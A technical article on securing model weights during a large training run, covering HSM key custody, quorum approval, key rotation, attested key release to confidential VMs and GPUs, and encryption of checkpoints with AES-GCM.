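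Some owners keep the root key in a key manager outside the cloud, where the cloud operator can't administer it. Google Cloud sends such a manager a justification with each request, so the customer can refuse any request whose justification it doesn't accept. AWS requires the manager to answer within 250 milliseconds, according to Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*. If 1,024 servers sent requests at once and the manager handled 1,000 a second in order, only about the first 250 would get an answer in time. The owner could avoid this by spreading the requests over a few seconds.

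Restarts add little to the load. If hardware failures forced a restart every three hours, the servers would make 8,192 requests a day, which would take about eight seconds in total at 1,000 requests a second. The same failures would lose about two hours of work a day, because each one would send the cluster back to its last checkpoint, losing 15 minutes of work on average.

A faulty job is more of a problem. With a key per GPU, one that crashed and restarted every ten seconds would make about 820 requests a second and could delay other jobs that share the same request limit.

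### What a quorum can approve

A single administrator with full control of the HSM could give any machine permission to use the root key. To prevent this, owners set a quorum, so that the module runs certain commands only if *m* of *n* named people approve, such as three of five. Each person typically signs the command with a private key stored on a smart card or token, and the module checks and counts the signatures. AWS protects its own key service, KMS, with similar controls. According to AWS, each KMS operator has a hardware token that authenticates the operator's actions, and AWS (2016) listed quorum-signed commands among the service's internal security measures.

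Some owners also split the root key's backup into shares, so that no one person can restore it. The classic method is Shamir's secret sharing. To split a secret *S* so that any *m* people can recover it, the software picks random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ₋₁ and forms the polynomial

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

where *p* is a prime number larger than *S* and *n*. Person *i* receives the value *f*(*i*). Any *m* values determine the polynomial and therefore *S*, which is *f*(0), while fewer than *m* reveal nothing about it.

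For example, let *m* = 2, *p* = 101, *S* = 42 and *a*₁ = 17. The first three people receive 59, 76 and 93. The first two can recover the secret by computing 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. The first person alone knows one point on a line, and for every possible secret there is a line through that point.

A larger *m* makes collusion harder but makes it more likely that too few people are available. If each of five people is away one day in ten, independently of the others, the owner can assemble at least three on 99% of days but all five on only 59%. With a three-of-five rule, the owner also loses access to the backup if three people lose their shares.

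Owners usually create the root key at a key ceremony, a scripted meeting with witnesses. Staff check the module's serial number and firmware, have it generate the key, and give each person a token. They also back up the key and test the backup by restoring it on a second module, while someone records each step. Barker and Barker require a record of how each key was generated and an inventory of all long-term keys.

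People can't approve the routine requests in the same way. If each approval took one minute, the 1,024 requests for a single start-up would take 17 hours, and the servers make another 1,024 every half hour to save a checkpoint. The quorum can instead approve a run or a policy. For example, it might let servers running a certain version of the training code use this run's keys for two weeks, with at most 5,000 requests an hour. The HSM or the software in front of it then applies the rule automatically. The quorum has to meet again only for unusual events, such as changing the code, copying the model to another site or restoring the root key.

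An intruder on an approved server can still misuse that server's permission. The hourly limit on requests does little to prevent this, because reading a whole checkpoint takes 1,024 requests, the same number as an ordinary restart.

Stopping access should be easier than granting it. An owner might let one security officer disable the run key in an emergency but require a quorum to enable it again. A malicious officer could then halt the run but couldn't steal the model.

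### Replacing keys during a run

Owners replace keys regularly to limit how much a single leak exposes. For a key that wraps other keys in storage, Barker and Barker recommend setting the limit by the number of keys it wraps. In the illustrative run, a run key replaced every week would protect 336 checkpoints and about 344,000 data keys.

Training can continue while the HSM replaces the run key. The HSM generates a new key for new checkpoints and keeps the old one only for decryption. Google Cloud does the same in Keystore, where each named key is a set containing one key for encryption and older ones for decryption. The new key must be independent of the old one. The NIST draft forbids federal applications from computing a new key from its predecessor, because someone who had the old key and knew the method could compute the new one too.

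The owner can also move old data keys to the new run key. As TechTarget's *AWS Key Management Service (AWS KMS)* points out, envelope encryption lets the owner re-encrypt the data keys without re-encrypting the data. The HSM would unwrap and rewrap 344,000 keys, which takes a little over a minute at 10,000 operations a second. Replacing the root key is even easier because the HSM rewraps only the run keys, about 13 after 90 days.

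Rewrapping doesn't help after a real theft, however. An attacker who has the old run key and copies of the encrypted files, with their wrapped data keys, can still decrypt those files. The new key protects only checkpoints the servers save after the key change.

### Backups and destruction

If the only HSM with the root key fails and the key has no backup, the owner loses every checkpoint. Large services therefore run many HSMs. At AWS, the HSMs in a region synchronise their contents and encrypt that traffic with keys they set up among themselves.

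Google's default encryption instead keeps its highest-level key only in the RAM of specially secured machines, apart from backups on secure hardware in safes at several sites. A new machine gets the key from others that are already running, and Google needs the backups only if all the machines in a region go down together. This makes the key highly available, but locked-down servers rather than an HSM protect it in daily use.

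Each extra copy of the key protects against loss, but it also gives an attacker another place to look and makes the key harder to destroy. Barker and Barker acknowledge this conflict.

Destroying a key is the quickest way to delete a large amount of encrypted data. In the illustrative run, the owner can destroy a handful of 32-byte run keys and leave 60,000 TB of unreadable files on the disks. This works only if every copy of the keys is gone, including backups and any plaintext data keys left on servers. Google says the wrapping keys in Keystore are "indefinitely recoverable", which helps after a disaster but doesn't suit an owner who wants proof of deletion. Its Cloud KMS service, which lets customers control their own keys, also makes daily backups to archival storage, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*. An encrypted copy of a key can therefore outlast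 the original, so the owner needs to know how long the provider keeps backups.

Deleting a single checkpoint is harder. Its wrapped data keys are stored next to its files, so any backup of the files probably includes the keys too. Deleting the originals doesn't help while the run key can still unwrap the copies. To delete checkpoints individually, an owner could add one key per checkpoint between the run key and the data keys, and store those 4,320 keys only in a small database with tightly controlled backups.

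### When the HSM is unreachable

A running job can continue during an HSM outage because the GPUs don't need the HSM to compute a training step. It can't save checkpoints properly, though, because the HSM has to wrap the new data keys. The servers could still encrypt the files and keep the data keys in memory until the HSM returned, but if a server crashed in the meantime, its data key would be lost and the checkpoint would be incomplete.

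A hardware failure during the outage would stop the whole run, because the servers would have to reload an earlier checkpoint and couldn't get the keys. All 8,192 GPUs would sit idle until the HSM was available again. If failures come at random every three hours on average, the chance of at least one is 28% during a one-hour outage and 74% during a four-hour outage.

Caching the run key on each server would avoid most of this. Google Cloud does something similar inside Cloud KMS, where each server fetches a master key when it starts and gets a new copy every day. A running server can presumably keep working through a short outage with its cached copy, but Google calls the first fetch a "hard dependency", so a new server can't start without it.

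Caching the run key on training servers slows revocation. If the servers kept the key for up to a day, they could go on decrypting checkpoints for up to a day after the owner disabled it. An intruder could get around even that limit by copying the key and ignoring its expiry date. A shorter limit wouldn't help much. At 10 GB/s, an intruder could copy the 2 TB of 16-bit weights from storage in 200 seconds, and a cache that lasted only 200 seconds would be useless in most outages.

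A key pair, which the NIST draft also covers, works better for saving checkpoints. Each server keeps a public key that can only wrap data keys, and the HSM holds the private key that unwraps them. The servers can then save checkpoints during an outage, and an intruder who steals the public key can't use it to read them. Loading a checkpoint still requires the HSM, so a hardware failure would still stop the run, but the latest checkpoint would be complete.

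Unwrapping is slower with RSA or elliptic-curve keys, but 1,024 requests would still take only about a second at AWS's default limit. The servers would also have to sign their checkpoints, because anyone with the public key could forge one. A thief could also copy the files now and decrypt them later if a quantum computer becomes able to break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. The draft includes quantum-resistant methods for wrapping keys, which would be safer if the HSM supports them.

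## How keys are released only to verified machines

Ordinary permissions depend on which account sends a request. If an intruder modifies the software on a training server, the server still has its account, so the HSM would still unwrap data keys for it. Attested key release also tests the machine itself. The key service checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the data key so that only the trusted execution environment (TEE) in that server can read it.

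On a GPU server, the TEE usually starts with a confidential virtual machine. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

### From start-up to a readable key

Suppose one of the 1,024 servers in the illustrative run restarts and needs the data key for its share of a checkpoint. The cloud operator's software starts the confidential virtual machine, so a dishonest operator could load a modified operating system that copies the weights elsewhere. Measured boot makes the change detectable by having the processor compute a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.

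The hash used to verify a machine can easily cover too little of its software. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a design for AMD processors in which the hash covers only the virtual machine's firmware by default. An extra setting adds the kernel (the core of the operating system), its start-up options and the small file system it loads first. Programs on the main disk remain outside the hash, so the operator could still replace the training code there. NVIDIA therefore encrypts the disk and puts the program that fetches the disk key in the small file system covered by the hash. If the operator alters that program, the hash changes and the key service withholds the disk key.

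The operator could also record a valid report from an honest start-up and send it again later. To prevent this, the key service sends a nonce *N*, a fresh random number. The virtual machine makes a new key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and computes

*d* = H(*N* ‖ *pk*)

where *pk* is the public key, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two inputs. The processor puts *d* in its report next to the boot measurement and signs both with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Intel's and AMD's reports each have a 64-byte field for this. The key service knows *N* and receives *pk*, so it can recompute *d*. An old report contains the wrong nonce, and if the operator swaps in a different public key, *d* no longer matches.

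The processor's report doesn't cover the GPUs, so the operator could attach a GPU with altered firmware or a device that imitates a GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the defence against this. Each GPU has its own key fused into the chip and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret from messages that anyone can read. The GPU then supplies its own signed report, and the driver lets programs run on the GPU only after the report passes. In the FLARE design, the server uses the CPU report to unlock its disk and checks the CPU and GPU together before training starts.

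A verifier checks the signatures against certificates from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA and compares the measurements with a list of approved values, called reference values. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge a report that passes. The reference values come from whoever built the software, so a dishonest builder could add code that leaks the weights and submit the resulting measurement for approval. NVIDIA assumes that the builder and the build machine are trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends reproducible builds, in which separate parties compile the same source code and compare the results so that one builder can't add anything unnoticed.

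The key service next applies the owner's policy, which lists the measurements and settings a machine must have. Anyone who can edit the policy could remove those requirements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and their key, and grants themselves permission to decrypt. Attestation still works, but the new policy no longer requires it. Requiring a quorum to approve policy changes would stop this, as long as the administrator can't turn that requirement off.

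If the machine passes, the key service encrypts the data key to *pk* and sends it back through the operator, who can't read it. The virtual machine decrypts the data key with its private key and uses it to decrypt the checkpoint. The policy must also reject machines in debug mode, because the host could then read the weights from the TEE's memory.

### Which part of the key service checks the policy

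Ideally, the HSM itself would check the attestation, so an attacker who took over the software in front of it still couldn't get a key for an unapproved machine. But in four real systems, software outside the HSM appears to decide whether to release the key.

| System | What the machine receives | Where the policy check runs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | A data key | Apparently on AWS servers in front of the HSM |
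| Azure Managed HSM | A key from the HSM that the owner has marked exportable | Apparently in Intel SGX enclaves in front of the HSM |
| Google Confidential Space | A temporary credential for the key service | In Google's identity software |
| NVIDIA FLARE | A disk key | In a software key broker |

A Nitro enclave is an isolated environment that customers create inside an AWS server. AWS lets the owner of a KMS key write measurements of the enclave's software into the key's policy. KMS also accepts reports from NitroTPM, which offers similar attestation for a whole server and probably suits GPU training better. But the default policy gives the customer's AWS account full use of the key, including decryption without attestation, so AWS advises owners to restrict it. Adding a rule for attested machines doesn't prevent unattested decryption if the general permission remains.

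AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) lists the commands its KMS modules accept. Front-end servers sign these commands and send them on behalf of customers. The decrypt command takes a wrapped key, the data to decrypt and a customer's public key, but no attestation document. The module therefore apparently cannot check whether the public key belongs to an approved enclave. Someone who controlled a front-end server and its signing key could presumably supply a different public key and read the decrypted data. An older AWS description of KMS supports this reading, because it describes AWS authorising requests on the KMS servers with its usual policy system.

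The security firm Trail of Bits warns in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) that connecting an enclave to an outside key service brings new threats even when the same company provides both, and that correct cryptography does not eliminate operational risks.

Azure separates attestation from key release. An attestation service checks the hardware report and issues a signed token with claims about the machine, such as the type of TEE. The key service compares these claims with the release policy. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says tokens from other attestation services may work if they follow the required format. An owner who doesn't want to depend on Microsoft for both keys and attestation could therefore try to run attestation elsewhere.

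Managed HSM is Microsoft's service for customers who want sole control of their keys. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, each customer has three HSM partitions on servers in different racks. A program in an SGX enclave, an Intel TEE that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine, controls access to each partition and is the only program with the partition's credentials. The enclave probably checks release policies, since all access control runs there, but Microsoft doesn't state this.

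This looks like the strongest of the four arrangements, since an attacker who took over the host would still have to break into the enclave. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* claims that even an operator with physical access to the host can't read the keys, but that is true only if SGX withstands physical attack. The owner also has to trust Microsoft's software. The enclaves recognise one another by Microsoft's code-signing key, so someone with that key might be able to introduce a version of the software that ignores the policy.

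An AWS KMS key stays in the HSM, and the training server receives one data key at a time. Azure instead releases the HSM key itself, but only if the owner has marked it exportable, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*. If the owner released the run key this way, every server could unwrap all the data keys under it. It would be safer to release the run key only to a few attested machines that unwrap data keys for the others, and never to make the root key exportable.

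In Google's Confidential Space, the owner packages a program as a container image, and an attestation service issues a token that describes the image and the machine. Google's identity software checks the token against the owner's conditions before the program can use the key service. The key may be in an HSM, but the HSM doesn't check the token.

FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. It uses an open-source key broker, and NVIDIA's example policy releases the disk key if the AMD measurement matches a specific hash. NVIDIA's design does not cover the security of the broker. An owner who wanted HSM custody would have to add it, for instance by running the broker in its own TEE and encrypting the broker's stored keys with the HSM's root key.

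### An HSM chip in each server

After release, a key sits in the virtual machine's memory, where a software flaw could expose it. Microsoft's Azure Integrated HSM, the key-caching chip in its new servers, would keep it in separate hardware. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* says keys never appear in the server's memory, even during use. Central services such as Managed HSM still enforce the policies.

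In the illustrative run, the chip could make it safer to cache the run key during an HSM outage. A server could keep unwrapping data keys, but an intruder couldn't copy the run key and use it elsewhere. The intruder could still use the chip to unwrap data keys for as long as they controlled the server, so the owner would have to detect the intrusion quickly.

Microsoft has released the chip's firmware as open source along with an independent audit, so outsiders can check some of its claims. Microsoft describes the chip as "engineered to meet" FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which isn't the same as having a certificate. The greater obstacle for training is still that the chip doesn't work with Azure's confidential virtual machines. An owner who had to choose between the chip and the TEE would do better with the TEE.

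### From a finished model to one in training

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their design for inference. The owner encrypts the finished weights, wraps the data key and uploads the encrypted files to ordinary cloud storage. The TEE runs a loader that works for many models and contains no secrets, so both the owner and the cloud provider can inspect its code. The loader fetches the files, submits its attestation and the wrapped key to get the decrypted data key, and starts the model.

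They consider three places for the key service:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider could bypass the policy, and so could someone who took over the owner's cloud account.
- A service on the owner's own machine avoids policy changes through the cloud account. The owner then has to build a secure key service that validates attestation correctly, which is difficult.
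- A service inside the TEE never lets the key out, as RAND requires at SL4 and SL5. If it keeps the key only in memory, though, at least one such machine must always be running.

A training run has to survive server failures, which is a reason to keep the lasting copy of the key in an HSM and have attested machines in front of it control who may use the key.

The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the model, so that an attacker usually has nothing to connect to. This works for a model that loads once and then runs for weeks, but the illustrative run needs its key service for every checkpoint and restart, so the service must stay online almost constantly.

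Training must save weights as well as load them, whereas the inference loader only reads them. If the cloud operator could choose the key that encrypts checkpoints, it could make approved servers encrypt the model under a key it holds. This key must therefore be part of the measured software or arrive over a verified connection.

Configuration files can create this sort of gap. In the FLARE design, the host can change a configuration partition that may affect how the program behaves, and can read the application's logs. These features help the organisations in a federated project set their own privacy rules and find faults. In a run under HSM custody, the owner would have to keep checkpoint destinations and keys out of the editable files and prevent the program from writing weights to the log.

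NVIDIA requires people to review all FLARE training code before it goes into the image, and the system accepts no new code while it runs. A research team that changes its training code every day would find this very restrictive. The system also disables logins and remote access, so an engineer can't connect to a stalled server to find out what went wrong.

The owner can avoid editing the policy for every new version by approving a signer instead of an exact measurement. One of Microsoft's sample policies does this for SGX enclaves. The quorum would then control the signing key and review each version before signing it. But old versions with known flaws would still have valid signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version that the key service still accepts, exploit its flaw and obtain the key. The policy therefore needs a minimum version number as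 well as a signer.

### Verifying 1,024 servers

The servers in a training cluster also have to verify one another, because they exchange weights and gradients. In a cluster of 1,024 servers, having every server check all the others would take about 1.05 million checks. Most pairs of servers never communicate directly, though. If the 64 copies of each pipeline stage exchange gradients in a ring, and each copy otherwise communicates only with the adjacent stages in its own pipeline, then 1,984 pairs are connected and verifying them in both directions takes 3,968 checks.

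Alternatively, one verifier can check each server and issue it a certificate that expires after a few hours. Other servers then check only the certificate. This is simpler, but anyone who controls the verifier can admit any machine. The Managed HSM enclaves avoid a central verifier by including the hardware report in their own certificates, so each enclave can check the report directly. FLARE's clients and server also attest to each other, and repeat the check periodically during a run.

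A typical server with eight of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs also contains four NVLink switches. With one attestation report for the CPU and one from each GPU and switch, each server would produce 13 reports, and the cluster's 1,024 servers would produce 13,312.

NVIDIA gives no timings for attestation in its FLARE design. If verifying a server took one second and a single verifier checked one at a time, a cluster of about 1,000 servers would sit idle for 17 minutes, wasting about 2,300 GPU-hours. Checking 100 servers at once would cut the wait to about ten seconds, so parallel checking matters more than small improvements in the speed of each check.

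When a server fails during the run, its replacement must pass the same verification before it receives a key. The owner can save time by keeping a few verified spare servers running. Managed HSM replaces its own failed instances similarly, and the new instance obtains its secrets over a verified connection without human intervention.

An insider could also exploit the replacement process by disabling a server and offering a genuine replacement with a probe attached to its memory. Attestation may not reveal this, because it shows what hardware and software a machine has but usually not where it is or who has physical access to it. The owner can make the attack harder by recording the identity of each processor and GPU on delivery and accepting only recorded devices. Adding a new device could then require approval from the quorum.

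Updates need careful planning because they change the measurements the policy must accept. AMD's measurement combines the firmware, kernel, first file system and start-up options in one hash. If each of the four could be old or new during an update, the policy would have to accept 16 hashes. Updating all four together reduces this to two. NVIDIA warns against start-up options that vary, such as timestamps. If each server's options included its own number, the policy would need 1,024 hashes for 1,024 servers running identical software.

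When firmware needs an urgent security fix, the owner must decide when to stop accepting the old version. If the owner stops immediately, the running servers can continue because they already have the weights. But the next hardware failure would send the whole cluster back to its last checkpoint, and servers with the old firmware couldn't get their keys. If the owner keeps accepting the old firmware until every server has the fix, an attacker has longer to exploit the flaw. Pausing the run to update all the servers at once is safer, but it leaves the GPUs idle.

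### Verifying a rack as one machine

With newer hardware, the owner has to verify a whole rack as one unit. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack, so 8,192 GPUs would occupy 114 racks. At a conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented NVIDIA's work on attesting the dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches in such a rack as a single trusted system.

Valid reports from all the parts don't prove that the parts belong together. In a relay attack, a dishonest operator installs a modified GPU and forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The genuine GPU returns a correctly signed report with the right nonce, and the modified one submits it as its own. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces a part after verification.

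A defence against both is to tie each report to the connection the part will use, much as the CPU's report includes the virtual machine's public key. If the genuine GPU's report includes a public key for its encrypted connection, the modified GPU can't complete the connection without the matching private key. The check has to cover every link that will carry weights, including those between GPUs and switches.

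Nertney and Gilson list this binding of separate parts among the problems the industry still has to solve together. They also report that implementations are inconsistent across the industry and that the standards for attestation policies have gaps. An owner whose cluster combines processors, GPUs and network cards from several manufacturers may therefore have to write and maintain much of its own verification software.

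## Encrypting checkpoints during the run

Once a server has passed attestation, it needs the HSM mostly for saving checkpoints. The illustrative run saves 48 checkpoints a day. They remain in storage after the GPUs' memory is cleared, so a thief could still steal them months later.

### From the GPU to shared storage

In a sharded checkpoint, each GPU saves only its own part of the training state, so no machine has to assemble all 14 TB. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The software reserves space in the server's main memory, copies the GPU's part there, and then writes it to persistent storage in the background. Training waits at most for the copy to main memory. It may not wait at all, because the weights don't change during the forward and backward passes, and the copy only has to finish before the optimiser updates them.

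*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) traces this path through 55 days of a real training run on 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each server copied its part of the checkpoint into a fixed staging area in main memory, about 48 GB on most servers. The data then passed through the operating system's file cache and over a dedicated storage network to a shared file system. Some systems also keep recent checkpoints closer to the GPUs. For example, the system in *BitSnap* (2025) keeps them in shared memory so a crashed training process can reload them without reading from disk.

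The weights are readable at every point on this path until they are encrypted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate checkpointing service that reads the training state through shared memory. Such a service would be a good place to encrypt checkpoints, but it would have to run inside the TEE, and attestation would have to cover its code. The service can also export other training data, such as activations, which the owner would want to encrypt too.

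Saving checkpoints in the background is worth preserving. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, it cut total training time by 4% for one model and 9% for a larger one, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026).

### Where to encrypt

A TEE protects weights in memory but not the files it writes. According to NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, the host may be able to read checkpoints that a confidential virtual machine writes to the host's disk. The owner can encrypt checkpoints at four points along the path, and encrypting them earlier means fewer people can read them.

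| Where encryption happens | Who can't read the checkpoint | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the TEE | Cloud operator, storage administrators, eavesdroppers, drive thieves | An intruder or malicious code inside the approved machine |
| Storage client on the host, outside the TEE | Storage administrators, eavesdroppers on the storage network, drive thieves | Also the cloud operator and host administrators |
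| Storage service | Drive thieves | Also the service's administrators and anyone with a stolen account that can read files |
| Self-encrypting drive | Someone who removes the drive | Also anyone who reads it through the running system |

Drive encryption is still useful as a second layer, for example if a program writes weights to a crash log by mistake. Drives commonly use XTS-AES. NIST approves this mode for keeping stored data confidential and is updating the rules for it, according to NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026). Unlike AES-GCM inside the TEE, XTS-AES adds no authentication tag, so the drive can't detect altered data.

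The first layer matters when drives fail. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a firmware bug at Meta left some solid-state drives stuck in read-only mode. A technician can't overwrite such a drive before sending it away, but this matters much less if the drive holds only encrypted data.

Encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses. Software that shrinks checkpoints therefore has to do so before encrypting them.

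### What encryption adds to a save

With confidential computing, the GPU encrypts the checkpoint for transfer to the CPU, where the virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again with the data key. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the transfer at about 10 GB/s per GPU in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, without explaining the difference. They found that one processor core can run AES-GCM at up to 13.9 GB/s.

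| Operation in the illustrative run | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1.7 GB from each GPU to the CPU | 10 GB/s per GPU | 0.17 s |
| The same copy at the slower measured speed | 3.5 GB/s per GPU | 0.5 s |
| Encrypt 13.7 GB on each server with one core | 13.9 GB/s per server | 1 s |
| Write 14 TB to shared storage | 250 GB/s in total | 56 s |
| Write 14 TB to slower shared storage | 40 GB/s in total | 350 s |
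| Pass 14 TB through one HSM | 1 GB/s in total | 14,000 s |

The HSM would take nearly four hours to encrypt a checkpoint, and seven more would be due in that time. The servers finish in about a second because they all encrypt at once, assuming the eight GPUs in each server can copy at full speed together.

The two storage speeds come from the 480-GPU run. Its storage could accept at most 250 GB/s but averaged 40 GB/s during saves. Each write request spent 93% of its time waiting in a queue. Using one core per server for encryption, the run's 60 servers could together have encrypted more than 800 GB/s, so storage would have remained the bottleneck.

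Confidential computing could still interfere with background saving. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing made an inference program wait for copies from the GPU to finish. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed almost all the delay. They didn't test checkpoints. Even if every save stopped training for half a second, though, the illustrative run would lose only 0.03% of its time.

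### Checkpoints and failures in real runs

The checkpoints in the 480-GPU run were about 1.3 TB each. That is 2.7 GB per GPU, somewhat more per GPU than in the illustrative run. The servers saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and *From Detection to Recovery* estimates that each save took between 18 and 32 seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a checkpoint size of 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter. The illustrative run uses 14 bytes because it also saves the 16-bit weights. It could leave them out and recreate them by rounding the master copy, which would reduce each checkpoint to 12 TB.

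How often a run needs its checkpoints depends on how often the hardware fails. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Published failure rates, such as Meta's rate for Llama 3 as reported in *MoFa* (2025), can therefore be scaled to 8,192 GPUs.

| Run | Published failure rate | Time between failures at 8,192 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
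| 480 GPUs (*From Detection to Recovery*) | One every 56 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 (*MoFa*) | One every 3 hours | 6 hours |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 10 hours |
| About 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | One every 18 minutes | 3.7 hours |

The counts aren't fully comparable because the first includes some runs that operators stopped deliberately. A failure every three hours is therefore a cautious but not extreme assumption for the illustrative run.

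Saving more often loses less work at each failure but interrupts training more. The Young/Daly formula gives the best interval as

*T* = √(2δ*M*)

where δ is how long each save holds up training and *M* is the average time between failures. With a 30-second delay and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about 13 minutes. If encryption adds half a second to the delay, the best interval grows by only seven seconds. Encryption therefore isn't a reason to save less often, and the illustrative run's 30 minutes is probably too long.

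### Keeping AES-GCM within its limits

A checkpoint can be too large for a single AES-GCM encryption. NIST SP 800-38D (2007) allows at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB, per encryption. The limit exists because the block counter has 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion 16-byte blocks, it would return to its starting value and the keystream would repeat. One server's 13.7 GB fits within the limit, but a single file with the 2 TB of 16-bit weights would need at least 30 encryptions.

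Much smaller pieces are more practical. A server shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and with one tag per file it would have to process all 13.7 GB first. If the file is split into 64 MB pieces, each with its own tag, the server can check each piece as it arrives.

But more pieces require more nonces. If the software picks 96-bit nonces at random, the chance that any two of *q* nonces match is about *q*²/2⁹⁷. NIST limits *q* to 2³², about 4.3 billion, which keeps the chance at roughly one in 8.6 billion. The limit applies to the combined total from all machines using the same key. If the whole illustrative run used one data key and 4 MB pieces, each checkpoint would need 3.5 million nonces, and the run would reach the limit in about 26 days.

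The alternative is to build nonces from a 32-bit device number and a 64-bit counter. These nonces never repeat as long as every server has a different number and no counter goes backwards, but failures can break both conditions. A replacement server might take over the failed server's number and start counting from zero.

Using the training step as the counter is also dangerous. If the cluster crashes while saving step 3,150, after some servers have written their files, the run might resume from step 3,000 and later save step 3,150 again with the same nonces. The new weights would probably differ slightly from the old ones, because large training runs don't normally repeat exactly. Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off some optimisations to make theirs do so.

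An attacker with both versions could probably work out the secret value behind the tags and forge new ones. If the attacker also knew the original contents of a piece, they could replace it with any data of the same length, including altered weights. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026), a draft from an internet research group, therefore limits each pair of AES-GCM key and nonce to a single use. The AES-GCM-SIV variant tolerates limited reuse.

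The illustrative run avoids most of these problems because each server generates a new data key for every save. Each key encrypts only one file, so the server can number the pieces from zero. The keys still have to be random. If all 1,024 servers started from a disk image with the same stored random seed, they might generate identical keys and nonces. NIST requires each device's random generator to be independent.

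For validated products, NIST also requires that the cryptographic module doing the encryption generate the nonces. In this design, that module is the encryption software on the training servers, so an owner who needs validated encryption can't rely on the HSM's certificate alone.

NIST is working on a successor to the 2007 rules. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at NIST workshops called the limit of 2³² encryptions a significant problem. One possible solution is to derive a new key for each random nonce. Another is a wider version of GCM with 256-bit blocks and a limit of about 2⁶⁴. NIST asked for comments on the wider version in June, before writing a draft (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). An owner who already uses a new key for every file doesn't need to wait for either solution.

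### Detecting an old checkpoint

Someone who controls the storage could replace one server's file and wrapped key with the previous day's versions. The old file has a valid tag, so the server would decrypt it normally and the run would resume with a mixture of old and new weights. To prevent this, each server includes the run, the step, its position and the piece number in the readable label that the tag covers. A server loading the checkpoint rejects any piece with the wrong label.

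In a rollback attack, the attacker replaces the whole checkpoint with an older one. Labels don't prevent this if the servers don't know which step to expect. The attack wastes computing time and could undo a deliberate change, such as recent safety training, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the usual defence. The software computes one hash of all the stored data, combines it with the value of a counter that can only increase, and signs the result. When loading the data, it checks that the signed counter value matches the counter's current value.

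The counter must be kept where the attacker can't reset it. Confidential virtual machines have no such counter of their own, so an outside party has to keep it, as *CVM-Store* (2026) points out. The key service in front of the HSM is a natural choice because the servers already contact it at every save. Some processors and security chips have hardware counters, but *CRISP* (2024) describes these as slow and short-lived. Speed matters less here, since the illustrative run would update its counter only 4,320 times in 90 days.

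All 1,024 servers should finish writing before the key service records the new checkpoint as the latest. If the cluster crashes before then, the run resumes from the previous checkpoint. If the key service recorded the new checkpoint first, a crash could leave an incomplete checkpoint as the only one the service would accept.

The owner sometimes has a legitimate need to return to an earlier checkpoint. BitSnap does this automatically if the newest checkpoint is damaged. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and after such a fault the owner may have to return to a checkpoint from before the damage began. A reasonable rule would let servers load either of the two latest checkpoints automatically but require a quorum for anything older. The key service can enforce this by unwrapping older data keys only with the quorum's approval. An attacker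 could still damage the newest checkpoint to force the run back 30 minutes, so the service should log every fallback.

### Restoring the run

In the 480-GPU run, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes across 20 restarts. Decrypting the illustrative run's checkpoint would add about a second if each server decrypted only its own file.

But each server computes with 125 GB of 16-bit weights, and its own file holds only a sixty-fourth of them. If every server also read the other 63 files for its pipeline stage, the cluster would make 65,536 key requests, which would take over a minute at 1,000 a second. If each server instead decrypts only its own file and the GPUs exchange the missing weights, the cluster needs only 1,024 requests.

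Some clusters recover from failures without using storage. Salpekar and colleagues restart only the copy of the model that failed, and its GPUs fetch the training state directly from GPUs in the healthy copies. With about 100,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The owner of a large run would be reluctant to give that up.

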